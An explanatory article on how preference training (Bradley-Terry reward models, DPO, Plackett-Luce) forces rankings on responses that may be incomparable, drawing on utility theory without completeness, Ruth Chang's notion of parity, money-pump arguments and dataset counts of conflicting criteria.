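# Incomparable responses in preference training: what forced rankings do to the data, and the alternatives

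## What does preference training assume about the ranking of responses?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. Developers collect judgements of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model to write more responses like the winners. The person or AI system that makes these judgements is called the labeller. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can choose between two answers. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) that both people and AI systems find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

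Two responses are incomparable when neither is better but they are not equally good either, which can happen when each has a fault that the other lacks. The standard methods don't allow for such pairs. Following a single comparison from the labeller's screen into the trained model helps show why.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases of the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), before proposing a shortcut. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, have labellers mark a winner in each pair, and use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. In the last phase, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning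 (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which made the procedure standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

A label is only a record of who won, so something has to connect it to a score. Nearly always that is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams:

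$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $\succ$ means "beats". The number $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that one response beats the other depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95% of the time.

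Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost, each label adds this to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reinforcement learning then looks for the language model $\pi$ that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

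where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when given $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this phase, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the responses that $\pi$ writes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

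Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of that last problem: the best $\pi$ multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

with $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the difference. Put what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model disappears from the problem:

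$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left(\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

DPO's loss is an average over the labelled pairs, so developers can train the language model on them directly, without reinforcement learning. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, but it computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities.

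When a labeller ranks more than two responses, the Plackett-Luce model takes over. Number the $K$ responses by their place in the ranking, $y_1$ at the top:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the labeller fills first place by choosing among all the responses, each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With $K=2$, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

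All of this is still in use in 2026, as one part of a longer process. Lambert lists three kinds of training that follow the initial training on raw text: imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. The leading companies don't publish their full recipes, and outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI labels they use, though Lambert reports that they still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nvidia publishes more. It released *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) with the separate reward model used in its RLHF. The later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a version of the model that Nvidia trained mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, to match human preferences in conversation.

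*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of how a turn of phrase spread through research writing, examines four open preference datasets. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 mixture. People judged the pairs in the two smaller sets, HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) and HelpSteer3 (22,000 pairs). Those two counts are what remained after the study dropped ties and kept only some subject areas of HelpSteer3.

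### Total orders, partial orders and a small example

The kind of ranking a set of preferences can form depends on whether the preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two responses, either one is better or they tie. They are transitive if, whenever response A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026), which studies how to find the best option from comparisons alone, assumes both properties, as is usual.

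Completeness and transitivity together give a total order, in which any two responses are either ranked one above the other or tied. As Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, classical utility theory represents such an order by one number per option, and a reward model is an attempt to learn that number. If preferences are transitive but not complete, they form a partial order, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Completeness is the more doubtful of the two properties. Drago and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who made it an axiom of utility theory in the 1940s, disputed it themselves.

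Partial orders arise naturally when responses have to satisfy several criteria. Take a question whose answer should be accurate, complete and in the requested format, and three responses to it:

| Response | Accurate | Complete | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |

A is as good as C on accuracy and completeness and better on format, so A beats C whatever anyone thinks about the relative importance of the three. This relation is Pareto dominance. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, define it for responses that automatic checks have marked as passing or failing each requirement. If $c_{ik}$ is 1 when response $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it does not, then

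$$y_i \succ_P y_j \iff c_{ik}\ge c_{jk}\ \text{for every } k,\ \text{and}\ c_{ik}>c_{jk}\ \text{for at least one } k$$

B is more complete than A but less accurate, so neither dominates the other. B is also more complete and better formatted than C but less accurate, so again neither dominates. The order therefore ranks only A above C and leaves B incomparable to both.

A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ranking that agrees with every comparison in that order. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and three of those rankings are linear extensions here: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. They differ only in where B goes, which the criteria do not determine.

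### Where the total order comes in

The assumption that one response must be better than the other first appears in the form that labellers fill out. Drago and colleagues count four possible outcomes of a comparison: the first response is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. A forced choice allows only the first two. Lambert reproduces an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, on which labellers could say how strongly they preferred one response. The scale had no midpoint, and the developers reduced its eight points to a win or loss for training. A five-point scale has a midpoint, but it means a tie, which is a different judgement from incomparability. AI labellers get similar instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries to evaluate their method, the prompt required it to end by naming one of the two.

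In the example, a forced choice requires two labels that have no basis in the criteria, one for A against B and one for B against C. If labellers judge each pair separately and correctly prefer A to C, the other two labels can combine in four ways. Three of these give the three linear extensions. In the fourth, labellers prefer B to A and C to B. These labels form a cycle with A over C, which also violates transitivity.

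A form with more options would not be enough, because the next step gives every response a single score, and any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Equal scores cannot always represent incomparable responses. If A is better than C, and B is incomparable to both, then giving B the same score as A and the same score as C also makes A and C equal, which loses the preference for A over C. Yamashita and colleagues make this argument with three programs and three tests. In Bradley-Terry terms, even odds for A against B and for B against C force even odds for A against C.

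Nor does it help to score each criterion separately and then add up. Counting a met criterion as 1 and an unmet one as 0, a weighted sum puts A above C under any positive weights, as it should. What it does with B depends entirely on the weights:

| Weights (accuracy, completeness, format) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | A, C, B |
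| 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | B, A, C |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A and B tie, then C |

Recent systems judge responses in more elaborate ways but still give each response a single score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgement as text, to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt, and then aggregates the results into scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses the mean of the scores on several rubrics (written grading criteria) as the reward. The last row of the table shows this method with three yes-or-no rubrics.

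A single score can still be reasonable. A developer who has decided how much completeness to trade for accuracy has made A and B comparable, and a weighted sum then represents that policy fairly. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, while granting that a reward model at best compresses preferences with many dimensions into one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls reward a "scalar modeling device" and distinguishes it from human values. But in ordinary preference training, nobody states the trade-off. Labellers pick winners, and the reward model learns whatever weights best fit their picks.

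Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions from which the Bradley-Terry formula follows. Every response has a fixed true value. Each labeller sees each value shifted by a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. The difference between a labeller's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. Under these assumptions, labellers who split over A and B are all estimating the same gap in quality, and some of them get its direction wrong. The assumptions rule out the possibility that no such gap exists. Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because choosing the best response doesn't require exact values. This is a weaker requirement, but it still assumes that a right order exists, which is not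 true of A and B.

They also point out that the data is sparse. A public leaderboard where people compare chatbots had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with just one other response, once. A single label on A against B doesn't show whether a second labeller would have made the same choice.

Finally, the loss treats every label as a true comparison. The term $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ keeps falling as the gap widens, however large the gap already is, so each label always pushes the two scores further apart. When the scores start out equal, "A beats C" and "B beats A" push equally hard, even though A is better than C on every reading of the criteria and the annotator may have picked B over A only because a choice was required. DPO has the same property, and its updates are largest for pairs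 that the model currently ranks against the label. If the model's implicit score for A is 2 above that for B, the pair gets a weight of 0.88 when the label favors B, compared with 0.12 when it favors A.

None of this is a problem when the responses really have a total order. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, using labels from a sentiment classifier that scored each text. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs. Because the labels came from these scores, they all agreed with a total order. Labels from people judging general helpfulness don't necessarily fit one, and the standard loss has no way to mark a pair as unranked. A developer who wants such a pair to have no effect has to leave it out of the training data. Drago and colleagues describe this as the common workaround when labellers can't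 decide, but it only works if the labelling form lets them say so.

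## When is neither of two responses better?

Letting labellers say they can't decide is useful only if someone can work out what they mean by it. Suppose a user pastes in a rental contract and asks for a bullet-point summary, and the labels show no clear winner between two summaries.

The two summaries may be nearly equal in quality, covering the same clauses correctly and differing in a few words. The criteria may also conflict. In the earlier example, response A is correct throughout but omits the clause on ending the lease early, while B includes that clause but gets the notice period wrong. Response C has the same text as A, but in a paragraph instead of bullet points. In other cases, the labeller can't tell which summary is right. The summaries might contradict each other about who pays for boiler repairs, where the clause is in dense legal language that a lawyer could work out but the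 labeller can't. Finally, labellers may disagree with each other. If one firmly prefers a terse summary and another firmly prefers a summary that explains each term, the pair looks undecided only when someone adds up their votes.

A forced choice records a win for one response in all four situations, although they call for different treatment. Near-equal summaries should be recorded as ties. The boiler question should go to a lawyer. When tastes differ, the developer has to decide whose taste the model should follow. When criteria conflict, more labelling won't identify a better response, because neither is better until somebody decides how to weigh completeness against accuracy.

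Drago and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating incomparability caused by incomplete data, an ambiguous request or an irrational labeller from incomparability caused by a real conflict between objectives. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) shows why we can't tell the cases apart from choices alone. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have begun undecided and then reasoned their way to a preference. Wang argues that a model's own uncertainty doesn't distinguish the cases either, since even odds between two options can come from equality, missing information or a conflict. The same is true when a reward model gives B a 50% chance of beating C.

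Values can also conflict without people disagreeing. Wang imagines a panel of ethics experts who agree on every value, are certain of their views, and agree that no single set of exact weights for those values is correct. The panel still finds some options incomparable.

A conflict between criteria doesn't always make two responses incomparable, either. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, meaning that neither dominates the other, because only the second option provides cake. Yet nobody finds the choice hard. Likewise, if B had put the rent at ten times the true figure, almost any labeller would prefer A, even though B would still be the more complete summary. Pareto dominance is therefore a cautious standard that leaves unranked many pairs labellers can rank.

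### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a traditional way to tell incomparable options from equal ones. Suppose a labeller finds neither B nor C better. Now repair C's format, which turns it into A. If B and C had been equally good, then anything better than C would also have to be better than B:

$$B \sim C \ \text{ and }\ A \succ C \ \Longrightarrow\ A \succ B$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". If the labeller prefers A to C but still doesn't prefer A to B, then B and C were never equal.

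The test is conclusive in one direction only. If A does beat B, then B and C may have been equal, or they may have been incomparable and the repair was large enough to make A better than B. The labeller also has to notice the improvement. Deleting a stray comma improves a summary, but a labeller who overlooks the comma will still call the pair even, and that is not evidence of incomparability.

Ignorance can also look like incomparability. A labeller who can't follow the boiler clause will stay undecided when one summary gets tidier bullet points, because tidier formatting doesn't help them understand the clause. So the labeller should have the relevant facts before the test begins. Wang makes this point with a case from Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student knew exactly what he would contribute to the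 war and how his mother would fare, he would still have no preference after a slight increase in that contribution.

The test applies to one labeller at a time. If half of a group firmly prefers terse summaries and the other half firmly prefers explanations, the group's vote will be split before the improvement and probably after it, even though every member has a complete ranking.

| Situation | One response gets a small, noticeable improvement | The labeller learns the missing facts |
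|---|---|---|
| Near-equal quality | The improved response wins | Still nearly equal |
| Conflict between criteria | Still undecided | Still undecided |
| Labeller can't tell | Still undecided | One response wins |
| Labellers disagree | Most keep their own preferences | Most keep their own preferences, unless ignorance caused the split |

Wang doubts that a simpler method, adding an "incomparable" button to the form, would work at scale. People would need conceptual training to distinguish incomparability from uncertainty and indifference, and a small group of trained experts wouldn't represent the public. The small-improvement test avoids part of this difficulty because labellers make only ordinary comparisons, and whoever analyses the results does the classification. However, the test requires at least two more comparisons for each pair, and someone has to write the improved response.

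### Several utilities that must all agree

Economists worked out the mathematics of such preferences decades before language models. Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that doesn't assume people can compare every pair of options. Aumann thought this assumption, called completeness, was inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Drago and colleagues report that Aumann also held that making people decide when they can't choose violates their rationality. Two years later, Aumann published a correction saying that one of the theorems was false as stated but held if a finite number of linear functions defined the preference, or if one of the other assumptions was strengthened.

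A single number per option can't represent an incomplete preference, as *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) notes in passing. The remedy is to use several utility functions and require all of them to agree. Efe Ok gave this idea its formal statement in 2002, according to *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023). If $U$ is the set of utility functions, then

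$$x \succeq y \iff u(x)\ge u(y)\ \text{ for every } u\in U$$

where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". All the possible relations follow from this one line. One option is better if every function puts it at least as high and some function puts it higher. Two options are equal if every function gives them the same value. They are incomparable if some function favours one and some function favours the other.

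Weights on the three criteria show how this works. Fix completeness at 3 and format at 1, and suppose a labeller thinks that any weight for accuracy between 2 and 5 is reasonable. Each weight gives one utility function, and these are the scores at the two ends of the range:

| Weight of accuracy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A beats C at every weight in the range, while B beats both at one end and loses to both at the other, so B is incomparable to each. A labeller who accepts a narrower range of weights can rank more of the pairs. If the reasonable weights run only from 2 to 2.5, B beats A and A beats C. If they run from 3.5 to 4.5, A beats B, but B and C remain incomparable. Repairing C's format would then make it beat B, so the small-improvement test would miss the incomparability. Pareto dominance is the extreme case, in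 which the labeller treats every set of positive weights as reasonable.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extended the idea to lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. A language model that samples its answer to a prompt is a lottery over responses. For two lotteries $p$ and $q$, the condition becomes

$$p\succeq q \iff \sum_y p(y)\,u(y)\ \ge\ \sum_y q(y)\,u(y)\ \text{ for every } u\in U$$

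They prove that such a set $U$ exists for any preference that meets the standard axioms other than completeness, given a technical condition on the set of outcomes. The set is also unique in a precise sense. The theorem was already in a 2002 draft of the paper. So we can drop completeness and keep the rest of utility theory. The usual reinforcement learning objective corresponds to a $U$ with one member, the reward model's score.

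*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests reading the several functions as complete preferences that must be unanimous, as when one decision-maker is really several agents. Wang borrows a similar picture from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold a different permissible ranking. Wang then imagines, but doesn't test, an AI agent with several reward models whose weights differ slightly. The agent prefers an option when all the models score it higher, and treats the choice as hard when they conflict.

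A labeller who faces a conflict also differs mathematically from one who can't tell which response is better. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision in tastes, where a person has one set of probabilities but several utility functions, from indecision in beliefs, where a person has one utility function but several sets of probabilities. The labeller stuck on the boiler clause knows that a correct summary is better, but can only place the chance that the first summary is correct somewhere between 30% and 70%. The labeller comparing A and B has no such doubt about the facts, but has several acceptable weights.

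It was also unclear whether anyone could observe these differences. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that economists can infer people's preferences directly from their choices if they assume those preferences are complete, but not otherwise. Eliaz and Ok partly solved this problem in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006). They showed that if the standard rule of consistent choice is weakened, economists can tell from people's choices whether they are indifferent or undecided.

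Suppose a labeller marks every response that no other response in the set beats. Offered B and C, the labeller marks both. Offered A, B and C, the labeller marks A and B but drops C, because A beats it. If B and C were equally good, the labeller would have kept both or dropped both. Under the standard rule this pattern is a mistake, but under the weaker rule it shows that B and C are incomparable.

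*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses choices of this form in a small simulation with two hidden utilities. Given the options 2.8, with utilities (7.25, 1.79), and 6.8, with utilities (9.47, 3.05), the simulated chooser picks 6.8, which is higher on both. Given 5.2, with utilities (9.1, 8.88), and 6.8, it keeps both options because each is higher on one utility, which a forced choice would not have recorded.

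Some evidence also suggests that people behave this way when they are allowed to put off a choice, as they were in one part of the experiment in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). Some participants departed from standard rationality only by sometimes deferring. For most of them, transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour better than the standard model did. The choices they did make were consistent, as one would expect from people who hold a partial order and don't choose between options it leaves unranked.

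### Chang's fourth relation

The vocabulary is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists several uses of "incommensurable", and some writers apply the word to options that people can rank but not measure on a common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more basic objection. She rejects the inference that two options can't be compared just because neither is better and they aren't equally good.

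Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Most writers assume that comparable things must stand in one of those three relations, which Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis. The argument against it is by elimination. Some pairs, such as Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity, stand in none of the three. Some of those pairs are still comparable, and they aren't just borderline cases of "better" or "equal", so they must stand in a further relation.

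Chang defends the key claim, that such pairs are comparable, with the chaining argument. Applied to summaries, the argument starts with a response so poor that B is plainly better, and improves that response in tiny steps, each along a single dimension, until it becomes C. B was comparable to the response at the start, and a tiny improvement along one dimension surely can't make two comparable responses incomparable, so B is comparable to C.

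The chaining argument looks like the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument relies on vagueness in the phrase "is comparable with", and that Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine it. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) raises a different worry, that the principle about tiny steps may assume what Chang needs to prove.

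Whether B and C are on a par or beyond comparison matters little for preference data, because either way there is no winner for a label to record. Both relations also differ logically from a tie. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out that parity, unlike equality, isn't transitive, so C can be on a par with B, and B with A, while A is better than C.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines that choose on people's behalf should recognise when options are on a par and bring a person in. Chang thinks that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, flipping a coin is permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not when the options are on a par. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a 2025 talk in which Chang criticised assigning weights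 to criteria and adjusting them until the outputs look acceptable, because no formula determines which option is best in a hard choice. A person resolves a hard choice by committing to one option, and a machine can at most predict that commitment.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on that distortion at scale produces misalignment. Asked whether the damage would be confined to hard cases, Chang gave the example of well-meaning parents who make every hard choice for their child. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up as the parents' version of a person. Chang also argued that if developers had built models that ruled out equality, so that one option always had to be better than the other, everyone would agree that the structure needed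 changing. A labelling form that forces a choice between two responses already has that structure.

The remedy is at an early stage. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's project as a one-year effort with simplified models. The project's main application is a recruitment system that flags hard choices between candidates so that the hiring committee can say which values matter most.

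Wang objects to Chang's argument on practical grounds. Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI it covers, and people have long accepted ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would also be useless and dangerous. These objections are weaker against changing how developers collect preferences. A labeller is already making the choice, without having to drive at the same time, and may well have noticed that it is hard, but the form gives them no way to record that.

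### A hidden ranking, or a vague word?

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, deny that any pair is incomparable. They hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, even if nobody can find out which. Sun and colleagues' assumptions for the Bradley-Terry formula imply the same about responses, since they give every response a fixed true value. Wang calls epistemicism a minority position and gives the usual reply, that the difficulty remains even when all the facts are known. A labeller can know exactly which clause response A omits and what response B gets wrong, and still prefer neither.

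An epistemicist can answer that the labeller doesn't know the correct weight of completeness against accuracy, and the labeller's hesitation doesn't refute that. But if such a weight exists, labels carry information about it only to the extent that labellers have some sense of it. A labeller who sees all the facts and still can't choose seems to have no sense of it for that pair. Averaging many forced picks would then measure whatever influenced the labellers' choices, which need not be the correct weight.

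In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, John Broome accepts that neither option seems better and that they don't seem equal, but attributes this to the vagueness of "better". Similarly, suppose we compare a fixed reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end definitely aren't, and those between are borderline. Nobody concludes that the borderline colours stand in some special relation to the orange. Broome says the two arguments for the vagueness view are not conclusive.

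An earlier argument of Broome's rests on what he called the collapsing principle. If we improve C little by little until it is clearly better than B, at some point it will be unclear whether C is still incomparable to B or already better. In these unclear cases, it is false that B is better than C, but not false that C is better than B. According to the collapsing principle, C is then better. That would eliminate the unclear cases, so incomparability would have to end at a sharp point. Broome finds this implausible and concludes that the whole region of apparent incomparability consists of borderline cases.

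Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds the principle dubious and the argument therefore unconvincing. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the claim that vagueness rules out incomparability, and presents a formal model that allows both. But Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without relying on the principle, arguing that the view explains most of what is puzzling about these cases.

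In practice, treating "better" as vague gives nearly the same result as using several utility functions. On one standard account, a sentence with a vague word is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. If each way of making "better" precise is a utility function, then "A is better than C" is true when every function ranks A above C, which is the same condition as before. "B is better than C" is neither true nor false, because the functions disagree. When labellers are forced to choose without stated weights, each has to decide privately what "better" means, and may decide differently from one pair to the next.

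### The money pump

The remaining objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers response A to response C, but finds B neither better nor worse than either. If it holds A, it may accept a swap for B, and then a swap of B for C. It would then pay a little to get A back, after which the same trades can be repeated. Philosophers call this a money pump. The forum post *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate* defends theorems of this general type, which show that an agent either satisfies some condition or gives away money. It argues that completeness is often just boilerplate in such theorems, and that their core ideas survive when a more realistic assumption replaces it.

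The usual reply is that incomplete preferences permit the losing trades but don't require them. An agent can adopt the rule of never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. It could then swap A for B but would refuse C, because C is worse than A. A critic can object that this agent, once it holds B, acts as if it preferred B to C, so it has completed its ranking after all. That is partly right, but how the ranking gets completed depends on the order of the offers, not on the merits of B and C.

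Even if a money-pump argument fully succeeded, it would show only that an agent should act on some complete ranking. Any of the example's three linear extensions would protect the agent, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another, so it can't show that a label of B over C is correct.

Forced labels don't even protect against the money pump. The agent in the reply avoids it by remembering what it gave up, but labellers usually judge pairs separately and don't see one another's picks. Their picks can therefore form a cycle of A over C, C over B and B over A, in which case the training data records the money pump's trades as preferences.

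## How often are two responses incomparable?

How much forced picks matter depends partly on how many pairs are incomparable. The small-improvement test would be the natural way to count them, but none of the studies below used it, so any estimate relies on indirect evidence. A few researchers have collected a separate verdict on each criterion and counted the pairs where the verdicts conflict. Many more report how often labellers disagree or declare a tie, which is much weaker evidence. These counts can be compared with a calculated baseline.

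### What chance alone would give

Suppose a labeller scores two responses on $k$ criteria, each on a continuous scale, so that scores never tie. Suppose also that the criteria are independent, meaning that the winner on accuracy is no more likely than the loser to win on completeness. Each criterion is then a coin toss. The first response wins every toss with probability $(1/2)^k$, and so does the second, so one of them dominates with probability

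$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^k=2^{1-k}$$

This is 50% for two criteria, 25% for three and 6% for five.

Many requirements are yes-or-no instead. Suppose the two responses face $k$ independent checks and pass each one half the time. The first response does worse than the second on a given check only if it fails and the second passes, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore does at least as well on every check with probability $(3/4)^k$, and the same goes for the second response. Adding these two probabilities counts identical results twice, and identical results have probability $(1/2)^k$. The share of pairs in which each response passes something that the other fails is therefore

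$$1-2\left(\tfrac34\right)^k+\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

or 28% for three checks, 56% for five and 89% for ten. The table adds two variations.

| Criteria | Continuous, independent | Continuous, correlation 0.5 | Pass-or-fail, each passed 50% of the time | Pass-or-fail, each passed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 28% | 4% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% | 56% | 12% |
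| 10 | 99.8% | 82% | 89% | 36% |

*Share of pairs in which neither response dominates and the results differ*

The last column is low because a check that nearly every response passes rarely separates two of them. Correlation between criteria also lowers the shares, because the response that wins on one criterion usually wins on the others too. For example, a model that has understood a rental contract will tend to summarise it both accurately and completely. Suppose the gap between two responses on each criterion is normally distributed, and any two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. We get gaps like these by drawing $k+1$ independent normal numbers and subtracting the first from each of the others. All the gaps are positive if the first number is the smallest, and all are negative if it is the largest. Each case has probability $1/(k+1)$, so one response dominates with probability $2/(k+1)$.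 For five criteria that is 33%, compared with 6% under independence.

Criteria can also conflict, which makes incomparable pairs more common. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scored one model's responses with two reward models, one for each of two objectives. On dialogue, the two reward models ranked pairs the same way less than half the time. On TL;DR, a summarisation task, they did so close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. But the scores are continuous, so these figures include pairs whose scores barely differ, which a labeller might well call equal.

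### When labellers judge each criterion separately

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with a tie allowed on each. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and wrote a reason for every verdict. In 225 pairs, or 10.2%, they preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. Each pair has one set of verdicts, so these conflicts don't come from combining the votes of people with different tastes.

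The share is low partly because annotators declared many ties on individual criteria: 94.6% of pairs on safety, 72.4% on truthfulness, 42.7% on relevance and 38.4% on naturalness. Ties don't fully explain it, because roughly 28% of pairs would show a conflict if the four criteria had these tie rates and were otherwise independent. Judgments on the different criteria evidently agree much more often than they would by chance. Some of that agreement is probably real, but an annotator who already likes one response may also give it the benefit of the doubt on every criterion.

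The count also depends on how readily annotators declare ties, because a criterion judged a tie can't conflict with another criterion. Annotators called naturalness a tie in 95.1% of the French pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. Differences between the French and Hindi responses may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

Older datasets give a wider range. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted the pairs on which different objectives favour different responses:

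| Dataset | Objectives compared | Pairs with a conflict | Expected if objectives were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% | 94% |
| BeaverTails | 2 (helpful, harmless) | 53.83% | 50% |

Conflicts become more common as objectives are added, as the arithmetic predicts, but HelpSteer has far fewer than it would if its objectives were independent. HelpSteer didn't label a winner and loser on each objective, so Li and colleagues had to convert the data, and a different conversion could change the shares. BeaverTails consists of safety-related questions, for which the most informative answer is often the most harmful. The choice of prompts and criteria seems to affect the share of conflicts more than anything else.

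People can often rank two responses even when the criteria conflict, so none of these percentages is a rate of incomparability. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a request for a senator's home address. The response that supplies an address scores about 10 points higher on helpfulness, and the refusal scores about 45 points higher on harmlessness. The paper correctly classes this as a genuine trade-off, but a labeller working under almost any safety policy would pick the refusal without hesitating.

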